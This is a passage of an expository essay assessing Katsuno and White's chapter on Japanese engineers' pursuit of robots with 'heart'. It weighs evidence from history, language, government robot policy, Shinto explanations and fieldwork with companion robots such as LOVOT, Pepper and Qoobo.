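# Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White on engineering robots with heart in Japan

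## What the chapter argues

"Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan" is a 2023 book chapter by the anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White. It is about companion robots, which people buy for company or affection, and the Japanese engineers who think these robots should have *kokoro*, or heart. Katsuno and White ask why the engineers pursue this goal and what the political consequences are when engineers, firms and officials call it Japanese.

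### The authors and the book

Katsuno works in media studies at Doshisha University in Kyoto, and White in social anthropology at the University of Cambridge. Katsuno has written about heart in Japanese robot-building since 2011, and in 2015 he published a study called "Branding Humanoid Japan". White's book *Administering Affect* (2022) is about how Japanese government agencies used pop culture and nation branding to turn anxiety about the country's future into hope. They work together on Model Emotion, a project about engineers who adapt psychologists' theories of emotion for machines. White described the project at a September 2023 workshop, and the German Institute for Japanese Studies summarises his talk in its *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation*. They have also done fieldwork together at a rural Buddhist temple, where a priest held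 a memorial service for 109 pet robots, as they recount in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*.

The chapter appeared in Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection on how cultures around the world picture intelligent machines. Cave and Dihal begin with the complaint that Hollywood stories dominate ideas about AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, while a mostly white, male, US-based elite shapes much of the technology. The book came out of Global AI Narratives, a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022 with money from DeepMind's ethics unit and two charitable foundations, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cave directs. The editors arranged the chapters by region, and Katsuno and White's opens the part on East and Southeast Asia. That arrangement invites the writer of a Japan chapter to explain the Japanese vision of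 AI, but Katsuno and White treated the idea of such a vision as part of what they had to explain.

### Kokoro and artificial emotional intelligence

*Kokoro* means heart, mind and feeling together, and has no single-word English equivalent. In a fieldwork scene on the anthropology blog CASTAC (2019), a woman named Aya, who says she has no interest in technology, strokes a small furry robot called LOVOT until its eyes close. She says the feeling people get from cute things "fulfills your heart" (*kokoro o mitasu*). She means the human heart, but roboticists also use the word for the machine, and they often try to stir the owner's feelings by making the robot appear to have feelings of its own. Pepper, a humanoid from the telecoms company SoftBank, makes eye contact for this reason. In SAPIENS's *The Rise of Emotional Robots*, Katsuno remarks that its gaze "evokes a feeling that the machine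 even cares about us".

Artificial emotional intelligence is the technical side of this. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, a journal essay on the same subject as the chapter, define it as technology that performs, recognises or records emotional states. They build on a definition by the media scholar Andrew McStay, who describes it as a capacity to "see, read, listen, feel, classify and learn about emotional life". The term covers any device that its engineers or users credit with emotional capacities, whether or not the device feels anything.

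White and Katsuno point out, as McStay's wording does not, that engineers have to decide what emotions are and how they show before they can write code for them. Those decisions carry cultural assumptions into the machine. LOVOT, for instance, ranks the people around it by "preference", with those who touch it most affectionately at the top. Its designers had to decide that touch is a fair measure of affection and that affection can be put on a scale.

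### The image of a robot-loving Japan

Techno-orientalism is the Western habit of picturing Asian societies as technologically advanced and alien. Kerry McInerney, who studies the global politics of AI, told the German Institute for Japanese Studies workshop that the East in this picture is hypermodern and morally empty, and stands for both the ancient past and a dystopian future. In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) give the films *Blade Runner* (1982) and *Johnny Mnemonic* (1995) as examples for Japan. In their view, such films both reflected and shaped American ideas about the country.

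The films date from what McInerney and others call the Japan panic. In the 1980s, Japanese investors were buying into the American economy, and many Americans feared that Japan would end up owning their country. Critics cast Japan as a technological cheat. Congress passed protectionist laws, and Republican lawmakers smashed Japanese products on Capitol Hill. Hate crimes against Asian Americans also rose. Two white workers who blamed the Japanese for lost jobs murdered Vincent Chin, who was Chinese American. McInerney finds the same pattern in current American talk of an AI race with China.

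The idea that Japanese people love robots is friendlier than all this, but it keeps the premise that the Japanese have some special relation to machines. People in Japan were promoting a version of the idea in the same years. *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics*, a talk given at a history of science conference in July 2026, traces the histories that credit the nation with a natural affinity for robots back to nationalist discourse of the early 1980s. Policymakers later used those histories for conservative ends. Neither the talk's abstract nor McInerney shows that the American panic produced the Japanese pride, and the safest reading is that the two developed at the same time and both drew on Japan's export success.

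Celia Spoden, of the German Institute for Japanese Studies, described how Western media exoticise a Japanese love of robots and Japanese media present the country to itself in the same terms. The Japanese half of this exchange is self-orientalism, in which people adopt an outsider's exotic picture of their own society, often to promote it. A smaller case comes from *kansei* engineering, a Japanese design method that translates people's feelings about products into design features. Some of its founders left *kansei* untranslated when they wrote for foreigners. White and Katsuno report that this disappointed colleagues, who suspected self-orientalism. The colleagues had some reason for suspicion, because Japanese scholars had originally used *kansei* to translate the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*.

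Anthropology News reports that SoftBank sold Pepper as the "world's first emotional robot" and that Sony gave its robot dog aibo a "lovable quality". Both slogans promote the robots' emotional appeal, but neither mentions Japan. The national claim has to come from a ministry, a journalist or an engineer in an interview. Katsuno and White's argument is largely about how the emotional appeal and the national claim become linked.

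### The argument step by step

Gray (2026), in the Stanford master's thesis *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, credits the chapter with documenting that an orientation toward heart, ahead of cognition, has been central to Japanese robotics engineering. White had similarly observed in Anthropology News that, across quite different companion and care robots, Japanese engineers try to build machines that express a sense of *kokoro*.

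Some makers have stated this priority in print. Hashimoto (2009), in *Kansei Technology and Robotics: Machine with a Heart*, divides information technology into the processing of physical signals, logical symbols and *kansei*, or emotional information. Human communication depends on *kansei*. Hashimoto argues that a computer needs a body to handle it, because *kansei* is bound up with the fact that people have bodies of finite size and lives of finite length. A robot is therefore better suited to it than a desktop computer. This is good evidence that engineers who work on emotion hold the priority, but little evidence about those who build welding arms, so "Japanese robotics" in this argument should be read as companion robotics and related fields.

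During fieldwork, White and Katsuno noticed that some *kansei* researchers described Japanese work as distinguished by its attention to emotion and heart, and contrasted it with Western intellectualism and rationality. Many of them thought this made it especially valuable in an environmental crisis, when the world needs sensitivity and coexistence. White and Katsuno describe this only as "a tendency among some" researchers, but they make a bolder historical claim that building a humanoid with heart has long served as a sign of Japan's distinctive approach to technology.

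The national label is useful to several parties. Government agencies and research institutes have invoked *kansei* to promote a style of design as distinctively Japanese, and officials have used friendly stories about robots to win acceptance for new technology. Šabanović (2014), who interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists, found that they invoke culture both to ground their work intellectually and to make the public more likely to accept it. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson goes further, holding that robots "mirror and embody state and corporate ideologies and priorities", a line from her book that White put to her in an interview. Commercial motives are the easiest to suspect but the hardest to tie to the national label because, as the slogans of SoftBank and Sony suggest, a lonely customer may want a robot with heart without caring which country it comes from.

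Finally, White and Katsuno observe that foreign academics have portrayed Japan through images of closeness between humans and robots about as often as Japanese roboticists have. Šabanović (2010) gives a careful version of the contrast with the United States, in a table of "dominant cultural models" that pairs an independent self in the United States with an interdependent self in Japan, as an aid to thinking about social robots. Writing outside academic journals rarely keeps qualifiers like "dominant". Pacific Standard's *Different Cultures, Different Robots* said that Japanese developers were making soul mates more than teammates, and compared the two to teriyaki and cheeseburgers. It is plausible that scholars who repeat the contrast as fact help to produce it, since an engineer who wants to call his work uniquely Japanese can now cite a foreign professor. But the 2022 essay establishes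 only that the habit is common among both foreign academics and Japanese roboticists. Showing that academic writing changed what engineers or ministries said would require tracing particular citations into their speeches and plans.

### Difference, cause and use

Arguments about Japanese robots often go wrong because people confuse three claims: that Japanese robotics differs from robotics elsewhere, that Japanese culture causes the difference, and that people use the difference, real or supposed, for political ends. One can be true without the others. A ministry can promote a national style of robot that exists mainly in its publicity, and a real difference in design may come from wages or subsidies rather than cultural beliefs.

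Katsuno and White plainly make a claim about how the orientation toward heart is used. Their subtitle begins "The Politics of Cultural Difference", and according to Gray, the chapter argues that this orientation works as "a political practice of cultural difference-making".

They qualify the claim about difference. In the 2022 essay they say that emotion became a research topic in Japanese engineering arguably much earlier than in English-language AI, where it long seemed marginal. But they also point out that Pepper, aibo and other Japanese robots draw on the theory of basic emotions, the American psychologist Paul Ekman's proposal that people in every culture can recognise the facial expressions of a few emotions. The difference is therefore one of emphasis and timing, and a single robot can combine both approaches.

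Katsuno and White's position on whether culture explains Japan's approach to robots is less settled. Kojiro Honda of Kanazawa Medical University told the German Institute for Japanese Studies workshop that Japanese people generally do not fear robots because of the ancient Shinto belief in a mind in every material thing. Katsuno and White do not make this claim, and their wariness of caricature puts them closer to Gygi, who examines the ideology behind such explanations in *Robot Companions*. Yet they offer a cultural explanation of their own, based on language, which is narrower than Honda's and easier to check. They write that the Japanese words for intelligence and mind refer symbolically to the heart as much as to the brain. Emotion was thought to live in the body, so intelligence seemed to need a body too, and "this is why" AI in Japan has gone hand in hand with humanoid robots. The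 2026 conference talk offers a rival explanation based on labour shortages, a slowing economy and companies that saw a market in loneliness.

An engineer may sincerely believe that heart is a Japanese gift to technology, and a ministry may find that belief convenient, so the claim about use is not an accusation of bad faith. Gray complains that critics have mostly tried to take apart what roboticists say about culture, when the roboticists treat it as a commitment that guides their work. She exempts White and Katsuno from this complaint. They take seriously the engineers who insist that "they feel that robots feel", and White has since called his approach "reparative", meaning that the critic gathers possibilities instead of only dismantling claims.

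### Does the study reinforce what it criticises?

Writing about Japanese robots with heart, in a book that sorts visions of AI by region, risks confirming the contrast between East and West. White and Katsuno raise this problem in their 2022 essay, which compares *kansei* engineering with affective computing, the field that Rosalind Picard of MIT named in 1995 for computers that recognise and express emotion. They concede that this kind of pairing is "all-too-common" in writing on robotics, and say they set it up to think beyond it.

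They turn to the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod for a way beyond it. In "Writing against culture" (1991), she argued that the concept of culture tends to "enforce separations that inevitably carry a sense of hierarchy". A sentence that begins "the Japanese believe" treats millions of people as having one mind and sets them apart from the writer's own group. Abu-Lughod urged anthropologists to find various ways of writing against the concept. White and Katsuno draw the milder lesson that anthropologists should keep the concept and diversify it.

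They do this by showing that neither side of the comparison is uniform. The supposedly untranslatable *kansei* has English and German origins. Its researchers disagree about what it means. When one of them, Akira Harada, surveyed his colleagues, he sorted their definitions into five themes, from intuition about beauty to the mind's making of images. LOVOT combines facial-expression recognition inspired by Ekman's theory with a warm body and soft fur that owe more to *kansei* ideas of comfort. These examples make it hard to speak of one Japanese approach to emotion in machines, and Katsuno and White's reply to the charge of stereotyping succeeds.

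The essay is less successful against the charge that the frame itself is harmful. Its two central sections still divide the field by region, with affective computing under the North Atlantic and *kansei* under Japan. White and Katsuno then conclude that engineers' construction of *kansei* as "a uniquely Japanese concept" adds cultural diversity to the idea of artificial emotional intelligence. They treat this as a gain, though only one paragraph earlier they had said the term could serve a nationalist frame. Their own evidence would support a different comparison, between engineers who read emotion from faces and engineers who try to build it up through touch and warmth. Japanese companies would appear in both groups, sometimes with the same robot.

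Katsuno and White study people who call a technology Japanese, so they have to report that label and the contrast that comes with it. That is a fair defence for part of this, but not for the passages where they rely on the label to make a point of their own.

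## Evidence from history, language and government documents

### From *R.U.R.* to emotional robots

In his talk at the German Institute for Japanese Studies workshop, White traced the history of the link between robots and feeling. He mentioned the mechanical tea-serving dolls of the seventeenth century, then turned to *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), the 1920 play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers who acquire emotions and revolt. Japanese audiences first saw the play in 1924, under the title *Jinzō Ningen* ("artificial human"). White thinks it gave Western robot stories a dark beginning, in which a machine's feelings lead to conflict. Japan was modernising fast when the play arrived, and he argues that artificial humans took on a different character in Japanese media.

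White's main example is Gakutensoku, an eleven-foot figure that the biologist Nishimura Makoto showed at an exhibition in Kyoto in 1928. It could smile and express fear, enlightenment and compassion. White sees it as the start of a Japanese habit of developing robots in front of the public, and as a hint that machine intelligence could exist in harmony with nature. Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's post-war comics, later made feeling a virtue, because his emotional intelligence helps him save the world.

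Most of the evidence about engineers dates from later than the evidence from exhibitions and comics. In the 1980s the entertainment company Namco sponsored a project on "the world of emotional robots", run by Japan's Foundation for Advancement of International Science. White and Katsuno report that its members tried to define what part emotion should play in relationships between humans and robots. They published a book in 1985, ten years before Picard named affective computing. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University started a programme called Emotional Engineering in 1970 and renamed it *kansei* engineering in 1988. These dates support White and Katsuno's claim that emotion became a research topic early in Japan.

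The evidence for the longer history is weaker, since it depends on which examples the historian picks. Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, cites the historian Kenji Ito's finding that popular images of the 1930s showed threatening machines coming to Japan from abroad, only a few years after crowds in Kyoto saw the smiling robot Gakutensoku. An American historian could pick examples such as the Tin Woodman of *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants a heart, and conclude that Americans have always wanted machines to feel.

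Gakutensoku and the Namco project are also more than fifty years apart, and their resemblance does not show that one influenced the other. Officials' later use of Astro Boy is easier to trace. The anthropologist James Wright told the workshop that Japanese authorities have long used characters like Astro Boy and Doraemon to promote technology, and gave Kanagawa Prefecture's 2016 Robot Town Sagami project as an example.

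### The argument from words

White also argues from vocabulary. Japanese has two common words for "artificial". *Jinzō*, used in the Japanese title of *R.U.R.*, is associated with traditional craft, and to White it suggests something made with heart. *Jinkō* is associated with modern technology, which historically meant Western technology. The Japanese term for artificial intelligence, *jinkō chinō*, uses the more technical word, but *chinō* covers emotional as well as cognitive intelligence. If White is right, the Japanese term for what AI researchers set out to build already included emotion.

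Such associations are easy to find but hard to check. White associates *jinkō* with Western technology, while Urbanomic's *Translating Chinese AI* gives almost the opposite reading. On that reading, the most faithful translation of *jinkō chinō* is "humanmade intelligence", because the two characters of *jinkō* mean "person" and "work", without the English suggestion of something alien to humanity. *Jinzō* also has unromantic uses, as in *jinzōko*, an artificial lake, which is usually a reservoir. The English "artificial" comes from a Latin word for craft, yet English-speaking engineers are not known for building machines with heart.

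China offers a fair test of whether the Japanese term for artificial intelligence led engineers towards emotion. Chinese borrowed its own term, *rengong zhineng*, from Japanese in the mid-twentieth century, and it is built in the same way. If the wording had this effect in Japan, there should be some sign of it in Chinese laboratories too.

White and Katsuno's argument is stronger where they link these words to embodied intelligence, and so to humanoids. But Jennifer Robertson told White in an interview that roboticists across national and cultural areas agree that intelligence requires a material body. If roboticists with other words for intelligence reached the same view, the Japanese words were not necessary for it. The words were also not enough to create an interest in heart, since Japanese engineers spoke the same language in the 1960s, when they were pioneering industrial robots.

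A word's range of meaning can still matter. A Japanese engineer can say that a robot should have *kokoro*, while an English speaker has to choose between "heart" and "mind". The Japanese word makes the goal easy to state, and perhaps easier to explain to a colleague or customer. To show that the word changed a design, one would need evidence beyond a dictionary, namely a proposal or laboratory discussion in which someone used it to settle a question, such as whether to spend money on soft fur or a better camera.

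### Robots in government plans

Japan's economic bubble burst in the early 1990s, as officials were realising that the population was ageing and would shrink. Spoden told the workshop that the government saw science and technology as a way to address both ageing and competitiveness. The trade ministry, METI, turned from industrial robots to social ones, which it hoped would improve quality of life and create new markets.

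By 2005 the ministry was planning for "partner robots" to become a key growth industry. At that year's World Expo in Aichi, which had more than 22 million visitors, about a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions, provided security and looked after children. The Japanese Robotics Association and a state agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, drew up special safety guidelines because, as Šabanović reports, they worried that accidents might "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". Several *karakuri ningyō*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), stood at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion, presented as ancestors of the robots inside.

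Shinzo Abe's first cabinet then made robots part of Innovation 25, a plan for the whole society that sought long-term growth up to 2025 through medicine, engineering and information technology. *What is "Innovation 25"?*, from the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, says the plan began as a promise in an Abe policy speech and had its own minister, Sanae Takaichi. Her council first met in October 2006, according to the same office's *Innovation 25* index, and the public sent in 385 opinions in a consultation that autumn and winter. The index dates the final guidelines to 1 June 2007.

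The plan's tone is unusual for a government strategy, as its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, remarked in *Interim report of "Innovation 25"*. The report opens with a message from Takaichi and then describes a day in the life of the "Innove Family", an imagined Japanese household of 2025. The government later turned the vision into a manga. Robots appear in the vision mainly as helpers. In the Cabinet Office's Japanese text, advanced care robots, regenerative medicine and drugs for dementia would make bedridden patients rare and sharply reduce the burden on families and carers. Wright said in 2023 that care robots had not come into wide use despite heavy investment.

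**Society 5.0.** Abe's second government followed with a national robot strategy in 2015 and Society 5.0 in 2016. The name refers to a fifth stage of human history, after the hunting, agricultural, industrial and information societies. Society 5.0 would join cyberspace to physical space so closely that data and machines could solve economic and social problems. Robotics is one component, alongside AI, networked devices and education, and the vision Wright and Spoden describe has more to do with data than with feeling. It later guided the Sixth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which was in its final stage when ministers adopted the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025* (2025) in June of that year.

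The government announced the Moonshot research programme in 2019, with a budget of 100 billion yen, and settled its goals in January 2020. Goal 1 is a society free from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. This goal funds the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's work on avatars, which included a robot double of the digital minister, Kono Taro. Goal 3 concerns companion robots more directly. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets a 2030 target of developing robots that behave well under certain conditions and that over 90% of people feel comfortable with. By 2050 the robots should match or surpass human physical abilities and "grow in harmony with human life". The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Goal 3* gives the example of a partner robot for every person, as common as the smartphone is today, that would watch over children, do housework and provide nursing care.

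Goal 3 is still running, but its emphasis has changed. Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, due to take over as its director on 1 December 2025, wrote in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy* that it would focus on general-purpose autonomous humanoids because of rapid advances in AI and trends in Japan and abroad.

By 2026 robots had become part of industrial policy on a much larger scale. Takaichi, now prime minister, set up a Council for Japan's Growth Strategy, which in March named AI robots as a key product. Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reports that the government expects the market to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040 and wants Japan to have a third of it. In June, Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* relayed a report of 10.5 trillion yen in public and private investment. That is about a hundred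 times the Moonshot budget, though it covers a longer period and includes private money.

In the aims and targets of these programmes, officials write about comfort, harmony, partnership and relief for carers. They don't ask for robots with heart, and they cite labour and growth as their reasons. The 90% target treats comfort as something researchers have to achieve by 2030, which is odd for a country that supposedly loves robots already. This doesn't show that the state has no interest in heart, but the emotional and national sides of the story are easier to find in its exhibitions than in its strategies. Gray describes a recent example, Ishiguro's "Future of Life" pavilion at Expo 2025, which imagined humans and technology converging over the next thousand years. The pavilion supports White's point about robots and public performance.

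### Gender, family and immigration

Robertson criticises these plans for using new machines to preserve an old society. Spoden summarised Robertson's view that Innovation 25 looks innovative but reinforces traditional values and reproduces stereotypical gender roles. Wright cited Robertson's term for this pattern, "retro tech". In *Robo sapiens japanicus*, Robertson writes that Japan's robot visions are "as much, if not more, about social engineering than nuts-and-bolts robotics", which The Japan Society quotes in its review.

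She explained to White how this happens. Robots are complex and expensive, so their makers depend on state and corporate money, and the robots tend to reflect their funders' conservative priorities. Most roboticists are men who have never questioned the idea that women keep house and men earn wages. When they imagine a robot for the home, they give it a role that already has a gender and design its body to match.

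The documents support part of this. The government chose to portray the future in Innovation 25 through a family, rather than a factory, a city or a person living alone. Goal 3's partner robot does housework, minds children and nurses the sick, work that is largely done unpaid by Japanese women. But relieving women of that work could weaken traditional gender roles as well as preserve them. Spoden noted that the government also encourages women who do unpaid care to take jobs. It may be doing so to find workers rather than to promote equality, but this doesn't fit a policy of keeping women at home. Wright's figures are more awkward for the government, because they concern who designs the future. Women make up 17% of Japan's researchers, and the directors of the Moonshot projects were all Japanese men, although Society 5.0 promised to overcome boundaries of gender and nationality.

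Spoden describes a long-standing strategy of using technology instead of admitting more foreign workers. The government defends its approach by pointing to the labour shortage. In her *Message from Minister Takaichi, Minister of State for Innovation*, Takaichi called innovation an engine of strong growth "even as Japan enters a phase of population decline". The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Moonshot Goal 3* cites the low birth rate and ageing population, and dangerous or understaffed workplaces. In 2026, supporters of a plan for 10 million robots by 2040 likewise argued that the machines will fill jobs for which there are no human workers, according to TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan*.

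This is a good answer to the fear that robots will take people's jobs, but it doesn't adequately answer Robertson because, as TechRadar also notes, restrictive migration policy is one cause of the shortage. A government can reasonably prefer machines to migrants, or want both, but that is a political choice rather than a result of the birth rate.

### Ancient Shinto or an invented tradition

The plans assume that people will come to accept robots, and there is a long dispute over why they might. Kojiro Honda's explanation is religious. In the ancient Shinto he described to the workshop, the universe has a spirit, and everything in it, including rocks and rivers, shares in four souls: courage, intelligence, fraternity and love. Humans also have a portion of the highest deity's spirit, which lets them reflect on themselves. Honda thinks this framework persists in daily habits, even though most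 Japanese people say they have no religion. A shrine in Kanazawa has a grave for the fish and shellfish that become sushi and another for old knives. He argues that robots benefit from the same attitude, which he calls techno-animism after the anthropologist Takuji Okuno.

Honda places this belief in the subconscious, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his claim. Someone who denies believing that robots have souls may be unaware of the belief. But Honda makes one prediction that others could check. Because Shinto treats the body as a shrine that must stay pure, Japanese people should welcome robots as companions but resist machine parts inside themselves. The state has taken the opposite approach. Spoden reported that the working group on Moonshot Goal 1 envisages even invasive changes to body and mind. Wright, however, described a lukewarm public response to cybernetic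 avatars. Honda would expect this response, but it could also arise because many people, according to Wright, distrust the government with their data.

Honda's evidence for the age of the belief is weaker. He relies on an eighth-century chronicle, the *Kojiki*, but interprets its theology using the work of Honda Chikaatsu, a disciple of the Edo-period scholar Hirata Atsutane, and the American astronomer Percival Lowell's *Occult Japan* of 1895. Gygi points out that scholars know very little about early Shinto. He traces the current picture of it as a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s who wanted to reconnect national identity with an original faith. One of them, Umehara Takeshi, used "ancient Shinto" for a layer of belief that he dated to prehistoric times. The scholar of religion Inken Prohl examined the group's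 writings and concluded that the ancient Japanese were very unlikely to have had a belief system one could usefully call animistic.

Gygi criticises Robertson, among others. Robertson is a leading critic of the robot programmes, but her articles repeat, almost word for word, a passage in which robots are "living things within the Shinto universe", and so accept a cultural explanation that helps to promote those programmes. She may be less committed to this explanation than the passage suggests, since she told White that roboticists' religious outlooks don't seem to affect how they work together in the laboratory.

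Šabanović argues instead that Japan's robot culture is an invented tradition, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice that its promoters present as age-old. Her best example is the *karakuri* dolls at the Aichi Expo. *Karakuri* had fallen into relative obscurity, and people began linking them to robots only in the 1960s, to answer the charge that Japanese technology came from elsewhere. This also affects White's history, which starts with the same dolls. Mateja Kovacic, whose work Gray summarises, traces a national robot culture to the strategies of companies and government, which used talk of manufacturing and gave robots a cultural ancestry. *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics* dates the rhetoric of robots as agents to the early 1980s. The dates differ because they refer to different parts of the tradition, and together they suggest that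 many people assembled it over about three decades, without a single plan.

Foreign scholars also helped link Japanese robots to Shinto. Gygi traces one story, about a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, from a 1993 magazine article to a widely cited paper by Robert Geraci and then to an essay by Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok. The magazine called the robot a "Buddhist Monk Machine", but the essay uses it as an example of Shinto. The people behind the robot gave a journalist a more practical explanation, that it never misses an anniversary and the service is free. In *Assessing the Japanese Turn in AI and Robot Ethics*, Galanos and Reisel (2020) find a wider pattern of Western scholars importing "Japanese" ethics without looking closely at their meaning.

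Documents can show how old a claim is and who made it. The critics have a much stronger case here, because the link between *karakuri* and robots is recent as a public idea, and nobody has shown an unbroken belief from prehistory to modern robots such as Pepper. Documents can also help test specific claims about what people believed. Geraci reports that Japanese factories widely held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s and dropped them as robots became numerous. This looks more like a response to novelty than a settled view that robots have souls.

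Evidence from history, language and government documents can't establish what people feel now. Habits such as thanking old tools may be real and may make a robot easier to like, even if the theology that Honda attaches to them is modern. People can also adopt a tradition that officials and companies promoted for their own reasons. Someone who grew up with Astro Boy may sincerely believe that a robot has a heart and that this is a very old Japanese idea.

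## Evidence from fieldwork with robot makers

### Whom Katsuno and White met

"The Robot's Heart: Tinkering with Humanity and Intimacy in Robot-Building", which Katsuno published in 2011 before he and White worked together, introduced the idea of tinkering that the two later applied to commercial robots. In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White (2022) contrast tinkering with the laboratory work of the 1990s, when several Japanese researchers tried to build a universal model of emotion but could demonstrate it only under experimental conditions. Toy companies worked by trial and error with real customers and discovered how much touch matters to people's attachment to a machine. Roboticists then learned this from the toy companies.

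Katsuno and White describe joint fieldwork mostly from 2018 and 2019. They talked with engineers, marketers and Buddhist priests who use robots in rituals. White attended the April 2018 memorial service for robot dogs, and he and Katsuno talked with its priest, Ōi Bungen, and with others over about a year. At Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, they met the head monk behind an android of the bodhisattva Kannon. White also went to a talk session for fans of the robot LOVOT and spoke with staff at its maker, GROOVE X. In June 2019 Katsuno introduced Qoobo, a cushion with a tail, to 20 people at his university, and three of them took it home for a week.

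These conditions are good for learning how people think about robots but poor for learning how common those views are. Katsuno and White identify companies and individuals but don't say how many interviews they conducted, and enthusiasts were easy to meet at such events. Even at the memorial service, which White and Katsuno call an "admittedly marginal scene", employees of the repair company that helped organise it outnumbered the owners.

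### Robots that evoke feeling and robots that read it

LOVOT's designer, Hayashi Kaname, worked on the aerodynamics of Toyota's Formula 1 cars before he joined SoftBank in 2012 and helped develop Pepper, according to a biography from Sabae City. He founded GROOVE X in 2015. CASTAC's *The Future of LOVOT* (2019) reports that he wanted to build something that resembled neither a human nor a familiar animal.

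The resulting robot is 43 cm tall and furry, with about the weight and warmth of a human baby. Its wheels fold into its body when someone picks it up, and its button nose vibrates when pressed. These features are meant to make the owner feel something, and they require no information about what the owner feels.

Other parts do collect information. A horn on LOVOT's head holds a camera, which lets the robot map a room and remember up to 1,000 faces. The robot can use face memory to recognise who is present, but not how that person feels. IFA Berlin's *Groove X, CyberLink and Macnica partner to improve smart robot* describes a later upgrade that is also meant to tell members of a household apart. More than 50 touch sensors register contact and help determine how the robot ranks people. That ranking comes closer to detecting emotion, but it infers affection from behaviour, so someone who talks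 fondly to LOVOT but seldom picks it up could rank below a child who holds it constantly.

Data from the touch sensors also goes into a diary that users read on a phone. GROOVE X staff told White that a son or daughter could, for example, use it to check on an elderly parent living alone. They could see when the parent picked up LOVOT and for how long, so the diary records the parent as much as the robot. The company also hoped to use the data to improve its software, though staff said it would use only what owners were comfortable sharing.

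In a 2025 interview in Robots Around the House's *The Potential of Family-Type Robots to Bring Happiness to People*, Hayashi explained why LOVOT can seem perceptive without a theory of emotion. He said the key to its lifelike quality is how quickly it acts on what it recognizes. A quick response gives the owner a sense of "it understands me".

Pepper and Palro rely more on reading people. SoftBank launched Pepper, a four-foot humanoid, in 2014 as a personal robot that reads emotions. Palro, a small humanoid that Fujisoft designed for conversation with older people, tries to detect states such as happiness and sadness. It also guesses ages, and according to an Anthropology News article, it dramatically overestimated the age of one of the article's authors.

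Qoobo, a cushion with a tail made by Yukai Engineering, is at the other extreme, with no head or face. Sensors inside the cushion measure how hard and how fast someone strokes it, and the tail moves to match. The tail also wags unprompted to encourage more stroking. The designers left Qoobo incomplete on purpose so that people would imagine the rest. Qoobo can't misread a face as Palro can, because it isn't designed to detect what people feel.

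### Ekman's theory in Japanese robots

The robots that read faces mostly depend on Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions, which usually lists six emotions, namely joy, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear. In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions down into small movements called action units. For example, raising the cheeks and pulling up the corners of the lips are two units that coders usually take together as a sign of happiness. A programmer can automate this process with software that finds the movements in a camera image, matches the combination to one of the six emotions and triggers a response.

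This convenience helps to explain the theory's success. White and Katsuno cite the computer scientists Ruth Aylett and Ana Paiva, who point out that many psychological models are too imprecise to run on a computer until someone turns their qualitative relationships into numbers. Computer scientists therefore tend to choose models that are already specific. A theory in which anger depends on upbringing and circumstances might be truer, but a robot using it would need data on both. An engineer may therefore use Ekman's system without believing that emotions are universal.

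Psychologists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett object that facial movements are not the same as feelings. A 2021 study by Barrett and others found that even professional actors varied in the expressions they used to portray emotional states. Anthropologists add that emotions themselves vary between cultures, and White told SAPIENS that "universal models have universalizing effects". A robot with six labels can record only six kinds of feeling, whatever its owner feels. The harm from errors depends on how the technology is used. When Palro mistakes tiredness for sadness, the result may be an awkward conversation, but the European Union has also tested software at its borders meant to detect lies from travellers' small facial movements.

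Accounts of whether LOVOT reads expressions appear to conflict. In their 2022 essay, White and Katsuno list expression reading among its functions, but add that company staff told them it had "not yet been activated". The German Institute for Japanese Studies' printed version of White's 2023 talk includes LOVOT's maker, GROOVE X, among the companies that use Ekman's model to read faces. These accounts can both be true if GROOVE X had built the function but not turned it on. The printed talk is also an edited text that misspells Qoobo as "Kubo", so its exact wording is weak evidence.

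In mid-2026 GROOVE X described LOVOT 3.0 as remembering each family member's face and responding to "subtle gestures", without mentioning expressions. It also promised that LOVOT will "react to your moods", but it was already using those words in 2019, well before White and Katsuno reported that the expression-reading function was off. The evidence best supports the view that the function was inactive when they asked, and the company's current description gives no sign that this has changed.

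Even without LOVOT, the American theory is common in robots that people present as distinctively Japanese. Palro, Pepper and AIBO all use it, and so did a "face robot" that Kobayashi Hiroshi and colleagues described in 1994, a year before Picard named affective computing. Japanese engineers were therefore using Ekman's categories before the United States had a field of emotional machines to imitate.

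Sony's engineers adapted the theory of basic emotions for AIBO. They gave it an emotional system modelled on those emotions, then made it develop through four stages, from infancy to adulthood, according to how its owner treated it. They also rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO should love its owners but sometimes say "nasty things" back to them. An engineer could reasonably claim this use of the theory as the Japanese contribution, but touch and growth are as hard to claim for one country as facial coding is. Furby, a furry toy that went on sale in the United States in 1998, a year before AIBO, also responded to stroking and grew as its owner cared for it.

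### Kansei engineering and affective computing

*Kansei* engineering is the better candidate for a Japanese tradition, because it has its own founder, societies and public funding. Nagamachi and others thought ergonomics, which was based on a standard human body, could not satisfy customers with different tastes.

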